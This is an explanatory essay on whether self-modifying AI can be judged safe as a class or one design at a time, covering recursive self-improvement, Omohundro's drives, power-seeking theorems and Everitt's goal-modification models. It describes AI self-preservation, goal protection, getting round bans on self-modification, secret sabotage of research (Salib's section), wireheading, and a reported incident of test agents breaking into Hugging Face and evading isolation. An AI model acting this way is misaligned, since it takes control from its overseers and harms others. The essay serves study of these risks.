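# Can self-modifying AI be judged safe as a class, or only one design at a time?

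## What self-modifying AI is, and what judging a whole class would mean

A self-modifying AI system can make lasting changes to what determines its later behaviour: its instructions, memory, tools, code, trained weights, or goal. Some systems only add notes to a file between jobs. Others edit the program that runs them, or help engineers build the model that will replace them. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each version is better than the last at producing the next one.

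Engineers normally judge whether a machine is safe by examining it. This works badly for an AI that modifies itself, because tests of one version may reveal little about later versions. One response is to judge the whole class. The verdict might be that no self-modifying AI is safe to build, or that every system built in a certain way stays safe however it changes. The opposite response is to assess one design at a time. A *design* here is one specified system, including the rules by which it may change, and a *class* is a set of designs that share some feature, including designs nobody has built yet. The two responses differ less than they seem to, because even a single self-modifying design includes every version the system can turn into.

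### What a system can change in itself

Most current systems consist of a language model, which is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and ordinary software around it. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write such a system as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the surrounding software, or scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). They leave out the working state of a single job, such as an intermediate plan, because the system typically discards it when the job ends.

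Text is the easiest part of an AI system to change. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers GEPA, which uses records of past runs to propose revised instructions and tests the candidates before keeping any. ReasoningBank changes memory by extracting strategies from runs that a model has judged to be successes or failures, then retrieving them for later tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, expands its tools by building a library of skills. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites it as an example of an agent editing its own scaffolding.

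Some self-modification reaches deeper, to the code that runs everything else. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can change its own core program through reviewed commits (recorded changes to a code base). A launcher and a supervisor sit outside the part it can edit, and the owner picks one of three modes that limit how far the editing may go. But the editable part contains the logic that reviews changes, along with the task loop, tools and prompts.

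Weights can change too. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a language model is given new material and writes a "self-edit", such as a restatement of the material as training data or settings for the training run. A standard training step then uses the self-edit to update the model's weights. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that improve the updated model's performance on its tasks. The model chooses what to learn from, but it can't change how learning works. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that the step that converts self-edits into weights stays fixed. In Hyperagents, another system in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the agent that proposes improvements can itself be modified, as can the agent that does the tasks.

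The nearest working example of an AI that modifies its own objective is the self-rewarding language model, which *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes as producing its own preference signal. The model grades its own answers and those grades guide its next round of training, so the grading standard changes as the model does. Researchers have studied direct rewriting of a goal mainly in theory. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models it separately from a change of policy (the rule that picks actions) and finds some pitfalls that arise only when the agent can modify its goal.

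### From Good's essay to automated research

The idea predates any system that fits it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

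Programs that could modify themselves in limited ways appeared in the 1980s. EURISKO, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could rewrite and test its own problem-solving rules. According to a survey by Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to weed out unproductive rules. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that survey, began working on systems that alter their own learning procedures. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement.

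The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to do so again. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) still called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept with no working example.

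The main change after that was the language model. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, while a model that writes competent code and plain instructions has far fewer possibilities to search. By 2026, researchers had built SEAL, Ouroboros, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps the versions it has evaluated.

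Meanwhile, laboratories began a different arrangement, using their models to build the next ones. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives a more cautious picture of the whole field. It finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also finds no systematic reporting on how far improvements in models come from an AI's ideas.

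When a program edits itself, the edit changes the system that made it, and software usually determines whether the edit stays. In a laboratory, staff decide what to train and whether to release it, and training produces a new network with its own weights, leaving the old model unchanged. Yampolskiy called the first arrangement direct and the second indirect, and he doubted that the second counted as self-improvement, since the scientists involved do not get any smarter. The practical difference for a safety assessor is that a program's rules for change are in its code, while a laboratory's are partly in its staff, budget and approval meetings. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* mentions one of the small cases in between, autoresearch, in which an agent edits the script that trains a model but the evaluation procedure stays fixed.

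Both arrangements produce *successors*, meaning any later version that a system turns into or builds, and successors need not resemble their ancestors. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), said that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better".

### A coding agent with fixed weights

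A simple example is an agent that a company uses to fix bugs in its software. The agent's weights never change, but it has a folder of instructions, which the model reads at the start of every job, and tools, which are scripts it can run. The agent may edit, add or delete anything in the folder, and its changes carry over to the next job. The company asks for one *safety property*, a condition that the agent's behaviour must never break. In this case, the agent must not send the company's code outside the company's network.

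*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent closely related to the hypothetical one. It starts with only a command line and writes its own tools while it works on a problem. One bug required it to write a tool that turned library catalogue files in a binary format into readable text. On a benchmark of 500 software problems, tool-making raised the share solved by 3 to 5 percentage points for each of four unchanged models. The hypothetical agent also has standing permission to rewrite its instructions, and it keeps its tools from job to job.

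The agent's *reachable set* consists of its starting version and every version that a finite sequence of permitted edits can produce from it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as an executable file containing both weights and code, and therefore as a finite string of symbols that can be represented by a whole number. In this model, the coding agent's reachable set is infinite. For every number *n*, the agent could write a tool that prints *n*, and no two of the resulting versions would behave alike.

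A storage limit makes the set finite but still unmanageably large. If the folder can hold one megabyte, it has 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible contents, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Most of those contents are gibberish that the model would never write, so far fewer versions are likely to occur than the limit permits. But which ones are likely depends on the bugs the agent encounters and the text it reads, and nobody knows those in advance.

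Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesize that the set of changes an agent can make may grow even while its model's weights stay frozen. For instance, an agent might write a script that isolates tests, then use it to check patches that it could not check before. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where a sharper tool lets the hands do more without making them more dexterous. They propose an experiment to test the hypothesis but do not run it. They also assume that a frozen model eventually limits how well the agent can do its work. That limit would not prevent harm, because even an agent of quite modest ability can write a script that uploads an error log, including lines of company code, to an outside service.

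### Four claims that sound alike

"Is it safe?" can mean at least four different things. Let *C* be a class of designs and *d* a design. Let *v*₀ be the version of *d* running at the start, and *R*(*d*) the reachable set of *d*, which includes *v*₀. Safe(*v*) means that version *v* satisfies the safety property in every situation it could encounter.

| Claim | With its quantifiers | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
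| This version is safe | The version now running keeps the property in every situation | Safe(*v*₀) |
| This design is safe | Every version the design can become keeps the property | ∀*v* ∈ *R*(*d*): Safe(*v*) |
| Every design in the class is safe | For every design in the class, every version it can become keeps the property | ∀*d* ∈ *C*, ∀*v* ∈ *R*(*d*): Safe(*v*) |
| No design in the class is safe | For every design in the class, at least one version it can become breaks the property | ∀*d* ∈ *C*, ∃*v* ∈ *R*(*d*): ¬Safe(*v*) |

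Testing and inspection provide evidence only about the version examined. They can't prove even that version safe, because Safe(*v*) covers every situation and a test covers one. The company could read the coding agent's two or three starting tools, try the agent on a few hundred bugs and watch the network traffic. Strictly speaking, the results would stop applying when the agent saved its first new script.

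To show that the design is safe, the company needs evidence about scripts that do not exist yet, which more tests of the starting version will not provide. A rule in the company's network equipment that blocks all outgoing traffic would come much closer to providing it, as long as the agent cannot change the rule, because the rule blocks traffic whatever scripts are in the folder. This evidence concerns the limits on change rather than the behaviour of any one version.

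A claim that every design in the class is safe also covers systems that nobody has designed yet, so no sample of existing systems can establish it. The argument has to show, from the shared feature alone, that any system with that feature is safe and will remain safe however it changes. One unsafe version of one design is enough to refute the claim.

Proving that no design in the class is safe also requires an argument from the shared feature, showing that every such design could become some bad version. A long record of failures makes the claim more plausible but cannot prove it, because the next design might be an exception. The claim is also hard to refute, since a critic would have to produce a design in the class and show that everything it can become is safe. It is much stronger than the claim that some self-modifying systems are dangerous, which means that not every design is safe,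 though many could still be.

Both claims are false for the class of all self-modifying systems. A program whose only permitted change is to swap one checked greeting for another is self-modifying and, for most purposes, harmless in all its versions. If a program is allowed to install any software, however, it can turn into one that violates the property. A class-wide claim is therefore worth debating only if it is about systems that share a narrower feature.

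Moser and colleagues study a related but separate subject, the *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. They call a gate *V* sound if, for every current program *p* and every candidate *q*, *V* accepts *q* only when *q* is better than *p*. This definition also covers all programs, but soundness is a property of the gate. A limit on what gates can decide across all programs therefore does not settle whether the coding agent, with its network rule in place, is safe.

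### Where the class begins and ends

Suppose the coding agent saves a note that the test server is down on Sundays, and the following Sunday it skips the tests. A new instruction or a line in a script telling it to skip tests on Sundays would have had the same effect. All three are lasting changes, stored in the same folder, to what determines the agent's later behaviour, even though saving the note looks like learning a fact and the other two look like self-modification.

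One way to define self-modifying AI is to count only changes that persist, as Ren and colleagues do when they exclude a job's working state. This rules out a system that only reacts to its current conversation, but includes the Sunday note. The definition depends on jobs ending, because an agent that works on one task for months can accumulate a lot of "temporary" state.

A stricter definition requires a system to change its own learning process. In their history of the field, Ren and colleagues classify Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm never changed. Their formal definition for modern agents is looser and includes weight updates by an outside training procedure, so SEAL qualifies. Yudkowsky (2002) drew a similar distinction in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.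 He called a mind only "weakly" self-improving if it acquires better ways of thinking on top of fixed low-level machinery, as people do, and "strongly" self-improving if it alters that machinery. The coding agent would be weakly self-improving, because its weights are frozen. It seems to count in full under the definition in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), which covers altering the components that govern an agent's learning and decision-making, because the coding agent's instructions govern its decisions.

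Others see self-modification as a matter of degree. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) places methods on a spectrum according to how much of itself an agent can modify and what remains fixed, and *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats ordinary reinforcement learning as a constrained form of self-change. The formal models of 2016 also include the standard agent as a special case, in which only one policy is available. This view seems to describe the systems most accurately, but it gives no natural boundary for the class being judged.

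Even the meaning of "self" is unclear. In GEPA, a separate optimiser revises the system, and Zhou and colleagues record this as a "teacher" update. Yampolskiy asks what "self" refers to once a system has replaced most of its own source code. He also uses "self-modification" in a much narrower sense, for programs such as viruses that rewrite their code to disguise it without changing the underlying algorithm.

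The way we define the class can determine how we judge it. A class that includes everything that learns would include a spam filter that adjusts to its user's complaints, and hardly anyone would call every member dangerous. A warning about the class sounds far more plausible if it covers only systems that rewrite their own learning rule, but that definition leaves out the coding agent, which can still write a tool that sends out the company's code.

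## The view that danger belongs to the whole class

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) described tendencies, which he called drives, that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. His main example was a seemingly harmless one, a robot built only to play good chess. He argued that these drives could lead even this robot to do harm unless its designers took care to prevent it.

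Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, judged a wider class than self-modifying AI. The class included any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He predicted that such systems would modify themselves.

### How a goal leads to the drives

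According to this argument, a system has a strong reason to improve itself, because speeding up its algorithms or its learning makes it better at its task from then on. But an edit that subtly changed its goal would last just as long and, by the system's present standards, would spoil everything that followed. Omohundro inferred that the system would study itself closely before editing anything, and would write out its goal explicitly so that later versions kept to it.

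He used economics to describe the goal. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, spending resources without becoming better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids losses like this only if it acts as though it were maximising the average value of a single scoring function, called its utility function. Competition and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that rivals already exploit, but a self-improving system could look for all of its inconsistencies and remove them before rivals exploit them.

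Once a system has a utility function, the other drives follow quickly. It will protect the function from change, since a chess robot that came to value something else would play less chess. It will also protect itself, since a robot that is off plays no chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a later post by Omohundro (2016), says that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this step. And the system will acquire energy, matter and other resources, because almost every goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

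Omohundro allowed some exceptions to goal protection. An agent might rewrite a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, delete parts that take up too much storage, or add a taste for revenge to deter an enemy. The formal models of 2016 put further conditions on goal protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general idea that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them.

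Omohundro argues that forbidding self-modification would not help much, because a capable system would treat the ban as a problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software that it could edit without changing its own source code. By the same reasoning, the coding agent that fixes a company's bugs would look for a way around the rule blocking outgoing traffic whenever outside help would make a bug easier to fix.

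The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from consistency to long-range goals. The expected utility theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about. An agent that scores only its answer to the current question is consistent, and it gains nothing by still running tomorrow. The chess robot has a reason to stay on because its goal includes games it hasn't played yet. The argument therefore applies to systems that plan for lasting effects in the world, and whether a given AI does so depends on its design and training. Omohundro himself considered the class dangerous by default, but he thought careful designers could build good systems.

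### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into theorems. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function, so they cover a range of goals.

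Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

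"Most" also has an exact meaning. The numbers a reward function assigns to states can be reassigned among those states in different ways. Most reward functions favour option B over option A if, for every reward function, at least as many of all its possible reassignments favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

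| Ghost (death) | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases because there are more ways to survive than to die. Any three different numbers would give the same result. With one way to die and *k* ways to survive, death is best in one of every *k* + 1 cases.

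Once switched off, an agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually settle in any of many states. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a given end state, such as shutdown, if others are available.

But four in six is a count of goals. It would be the probability that a real agent avoids the ghost if all six reassignments were equally likely, but engineers choose rewards deliberately. A designer who assigns a reward of 10 to the ghost gets an agent that dies every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, though they add that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

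Even for optimal agents, gaining power can be a waste of time. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to a junction with three destinations, and another leads more directly to two of them. The three-way junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct road is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because it is quicker whenever the best destination is one of those two. They also say that they have no formal account of when gaining power takes it away from others, which is what matters for human safety.

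### From optimal agents to trained networks

Real AI systems are rarely optimal and seldom see the full state of their environment, so Turner and colleagues say that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli tried to address part of this problem by dropping the assumption of optimality. Their theorem requires only that a decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings changes which outcomes it produces. If every setting that leads to A has *n* variants of its own that lead to B, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A.

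The theorem covers some very unintelligent procedures. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it avoids death for five of its six settings without maximising anything. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, because that procedure is not retargetable.

A training process can also count as a decision procedure, with the reward function as its setting and the trained network as its result. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the reward cannot make it go elsewhere. A method that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, might stay in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword. Swapping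 the two rewards would then make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are generally easier to retarget, in which case the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

Their next step, which they call speculation, is that advanced training might give a network internal goals, and that different rewards might produce different goals. But they also point out that a network trained on a reward need not end up pursuing it. Their results do not apply if training is not retargetable, and are no cause for concern if the AI's goals match people's interests. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges and do not establish the kind of instrumental convergence that predictions of catastrophe need. Turner himself now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety, and prefers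 the later paper.

The best answer to the objection that real networks are different may be the behaviour of some of them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had put effort into getting better internet access because it might be generally useful. Omohundro predicted this kind of resource acquisition, and these agents were trained networks. Some agents also sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others, which fits less well with the drive for self-protection he predicted. All of the agents came from one company's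 tests, so the episode is weak evidence about other designs.

### A class defined by how its members are built

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the much stronger claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding. A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task.

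Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers write the training procedure but do not choose the goals the system ends up with. Training adjusts billions of weights, and nobody can read the system's goals from them. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who care about many other things. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly unintended goals, and to pursue them by taking resources that humans need.

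Whether a system belongs to this class depends on how engineers build it and has little to do with whether it modifies itself. A superintelligence whose weights never changed after training would belong. The bug-fixing agent would not, because it is nowhere near superintelligent. Neither would a system that engineers had built from principles they fully understood, however often it rewrote itself. Self-improvement matters to the argument mainly as one way for an AI to become superintelligent.

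Whether a system belongs to the class also depends on what its builders know. If researchers learned to read a network's goals from its weights, the same training method could produce systems outside the class. This makes the boundary hard to draw, since every laboratory can say that its newest technique helps it understand its systems better. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that a new technique should place a system outside the class only if it lets the builders control the system's goals.

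The power-seeking theorems cannot support a claim this strong on their own, because they cover only "most goals" and a good engineer would aim for one of the exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that builders cannot use training to aim for particular goals. If builders are in effect picking goals blindly, and safe goals are very rare, then every system they build will almost certainly be dangerous. But the rarity of safe goals is much weaker evidence about the systems people actually build if training can steer a system even roughly towards those goals.

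### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib accepts the standard case for AI risk and uses it against one of Omohundro's drives, self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that it threatens people. By "want" and "fear" he means only that a system acts as if it wanted or feared things.

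Salib imagines an AI trained to produce paper clips that has come to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It makes more clips, so it is an improvement by the training objective, but to the first AI it is a rival that wastes metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if the original aims to maximise the metal that it bends itself.

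Trained systems do pick up goals in this way. Salib cites an agent that researchers rewarded only for opening chests, in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Whether an AI improves itself then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and solving alignment, meaning giving a successor the goals its maker intends. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have some influence over it.

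Salib and Omohundro agree that a bad edit could ruin a system's goal. Omohundro expected the system to study itself until it could edit safely, while Salib expects it to find this too hard and stop. Salib's argument seems strongest for retraining, which can change a network's goals in ways that nobody can inspect. It is much weaker for an agent that adds a script to a folder without changing its weights. Salib treats faster hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement, though he thinks even a large gain in speed might change an AI's priorities.

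Self-improvement could also happen without any AI choosing it for its own ends. SEAL updates its weights because researchers built it to, and Claude writes code for Anthropic because engineers assign the work. Salib accepts that people might improve AI past human level themselves, or with narrow systems that have no grasp of their own goals. An AI that did not recognize the danger, or one that had solved alignment, would also have no reason to avoid improving itself.

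An AI that declined to improve itself would not necessarily be safe. Salib suggests that such systems might secretly stop humans from building better ones by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He presents this as possibly good news, since it could prevent a superintelligence. But the AI systems would also be taking control of a decision away from people, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect.

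### What a tendency can justify

A tendency across a class can justify caution about all of its members even if most are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the designs in a class are dangerous and nobody can tell which. If the harm from a disaster would be 100 times the benefit of a success, building one is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below about 1%. Refusing to build any of them would be reasonable, even though 70% would have been fine. Proposals to ban a class can rest on this reasoning without proof that every member is dangerous.

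The 30% chance of danger applies to a design only while we know nothing else about it. Suppose that 95% of the safe designs pass a certain test, and 90% of the dangerous ones pass too, perhaps because they behave well when they detect a test. A pass then lowers the chance of danger only from 30% to 29%. If just 5% of the dangerous designs could pass, a pass would lower it to about 2%, which is a large improvement but still twice the acceptable risk at these stakes.

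The same calculation applies to the bug-fixing agent. A clean record is weak evidence that it wouldn't try to get around the network rule when a task required it, because an agent that would try might never have been given such a task.

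## The view that each design must be judged on its own

People who reject class-wide warnings usually accept that some self-modifying systems would be dangerous. They object that the term "self-modifying AI" leaves out the details that determine whether a system does harm, such as how it evaluates changes to itself, what it can access and who can stop it. If they are right, the average risk across the class is a poor guide to the risk of any one system, so assessors have to examine each design.

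### Learning from early systems

Ben Goertzel argued along these lines in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, a 2010 blog post that IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, republished. He was developing OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had provided some of OpenCog's first funding. When Goertzel wrote about his work online, commenters told him that creating an AGI without first proving it safe was essentially the same as killing everyone.

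Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this view, so he reconstructed one with four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon stop respecting them. The third is that an AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that people have little hope of stopping. The fourth is that a hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AGI started with a provably friendly design. Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff would be to end badly without such a design, and suspected that the odds depend on "many features of the AGI" that researchers would identify by experimenting.

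Goertzel's plan was to build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, study their ethics and abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. The plan works only if early systems are weak enough to study safely. Goertzel thought they would be because he expected gradual progress, with no hard takeoff before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

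He was just as doubtful about proofs of safety. A proof depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. That would also weaken the case for judging each design on its own. If nobody can predict a system's behaviour from its design, assessors can't learn much by reading the design and must watch the system instead, which tells them little about its later versions.

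### What a class description leaves out

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that the best-known disaster scenarios describe one kind of design and treat it as the only kind. In the scenario of the title, an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore says the story assumes a "Canonical Logical AI", which stores knowledge as statements made of symbols with clear meanings, reasons by logical rules, and chooses actions to maximise an explicit score.

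The nanny's programmers would tell it that its reasoning had gone wrong. According to Loosemore, the disaster would then happen only if the nanny treated its own conclusions as beyond question. But a superintelligent system would know that its reasoning is fallible, since its abstract concepts are vague and it has to cut its searches short. He concludes that the design contradicts itself. He rejects Omohundro's drives for the same reason, because he thinks only a system that never doubted its conclusions would pursue efficiency so single-mindedly.

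Loosemore's alternative to a logical AI is "swarm relaxation", in which many small units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system has no single goal statement, so one mistake in the wording cannot ruin everything. He counts about seven billion human-level systems of the swarm kind, namely people, and none of the logical kind. He predicts that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the essay he posted on a forum, he says more cautiously that it would make itself "(probably) safer".

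The contradiction is less clear than Loosemore suggests. A system can know that it makes mistakes and still judge every plan, including any plan to listen to its programmers' complaints, by the scoring rule they wrote. One reader of his forum essay also objected that the scenarios are only illustrations, and that ruling them out would leave many other ways to fail. Loosemore's claim that swarms are a safer class looks doubtful too. Language models seem closer to his swarms than to his logical AI, because they spread what they learn across billions of weights and have no explicit list of goals, yet agents running on such models broke into Hugging Face.

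In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI needs self-modifying agents. AI can perform more and more of the tasks that make up AI research. Drexler expects this to make AI improve faster and faster, but through a distributed development process instead of inside one opaque agent. This process produces services that each do a particular job, such as translation or developing new services. He argues that strongly self-modifying agents will become less useful as they become easier to build, because people will already have services that do the same work. He still sees plenty of risk, including that someone might use the services to build a dangerous agent.

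The coding agent that fixes a company's bugs could work this way. When it lacked a tool, it would ask a separate service to build and test one before anyone installed it. The company might end up with the same tools as it would with a self-modifying agent, but it could inspect each one first. However, Drexler's argument is about which designs are useful, and people may build self-modifying agents anyway, as the makers of Ouroboros did.

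Many smaller features matter too. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list persistence, because a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its specification. They also ask whether a system can access its own code, whether an operator can halt it, and whether it has a model of itself, which would let it plan changes to itself. Two coding agents with the same permission to edit their tools could differ on every point. One might have its folder erased every Friday and have no access to its own program, while the other keeps all its files and runs with administrator rights.

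### Three agents with the same powers

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, provides the best formal support for this view. They compare three agents that can make any change to themselves at any time and differ only in how they calculate the value of an action.

At each step, the agent chooses an action *a*. One part of the action affects the world, and the other installs the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. A utility function *u* scores each step between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ again sets the weight of later steps.

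Let *h* be the history before the action and *h*⁺ the history after the action and the observation. The agent's current policy is π, and the action installs the utility function *u*′ and policy π′. *V*(*h*⁺, π) is the value of continuing from *h*⁺ under policy π, calculated by applying the same formula at each later step, and E is the average over possible observations.

| Agent | Value of action *a* after history *h* | Who scores the future | Who the agent expects to act |
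|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′(*h*⁺) + γ*V*(*h*⁺, π)] | The new utility function | The current policy |
| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*⁺) + γ*V*(*h*⁺, π)] | The current utility function | The current policy |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*⁺) + γ*V*(*h*⁺, π′)] | The current utility function | The new policy |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug in the program lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing properly. The total value of playing on is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the agent uses the command, it still earns 0.5 for its present move, but afterwards it has no reason to play well and earns nothing by its original utility function.

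| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Uses the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent scores the future by its new standard, which rates everything as perfect, so it expects the maximum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to this standard is optimal for a hedonistic agent after any history. In their worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and might be hard to stop.

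The ignorant agent keeps its original standard but assumes it will continue to choose moves as it does now, even after the command. It therefore sees no difference between the two options and could ruin itself by accident. Physical damage can have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

The realistic agent predicts that its successor would play badly, and counts this as a loss. The paper proves by induction that such an agent makes only harmless changes. Suppose the present policy always takes the best action by the original utility function. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so installing a policy that would act worse after any one of them would lower the expected value. The present policy would therefore reject it, and the same reasoning applies to each later policy. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility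 Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result by assuming that an agent modifies itself only for a definite gain, but the 2016 proof allows the agent to break ties in any way.

All three agents can rewrite their own goals, yet one seeks a harmful change, another might make one by accident, and the third avoids it. This strongly supports the claim that safety depends on design. But the theorem about realistic agents covers a whole class, since it holds for every utility function in the model, and the agents don't have to be examined individually. A class narrower than "self-modifying" may therefore still be judged as a whole.

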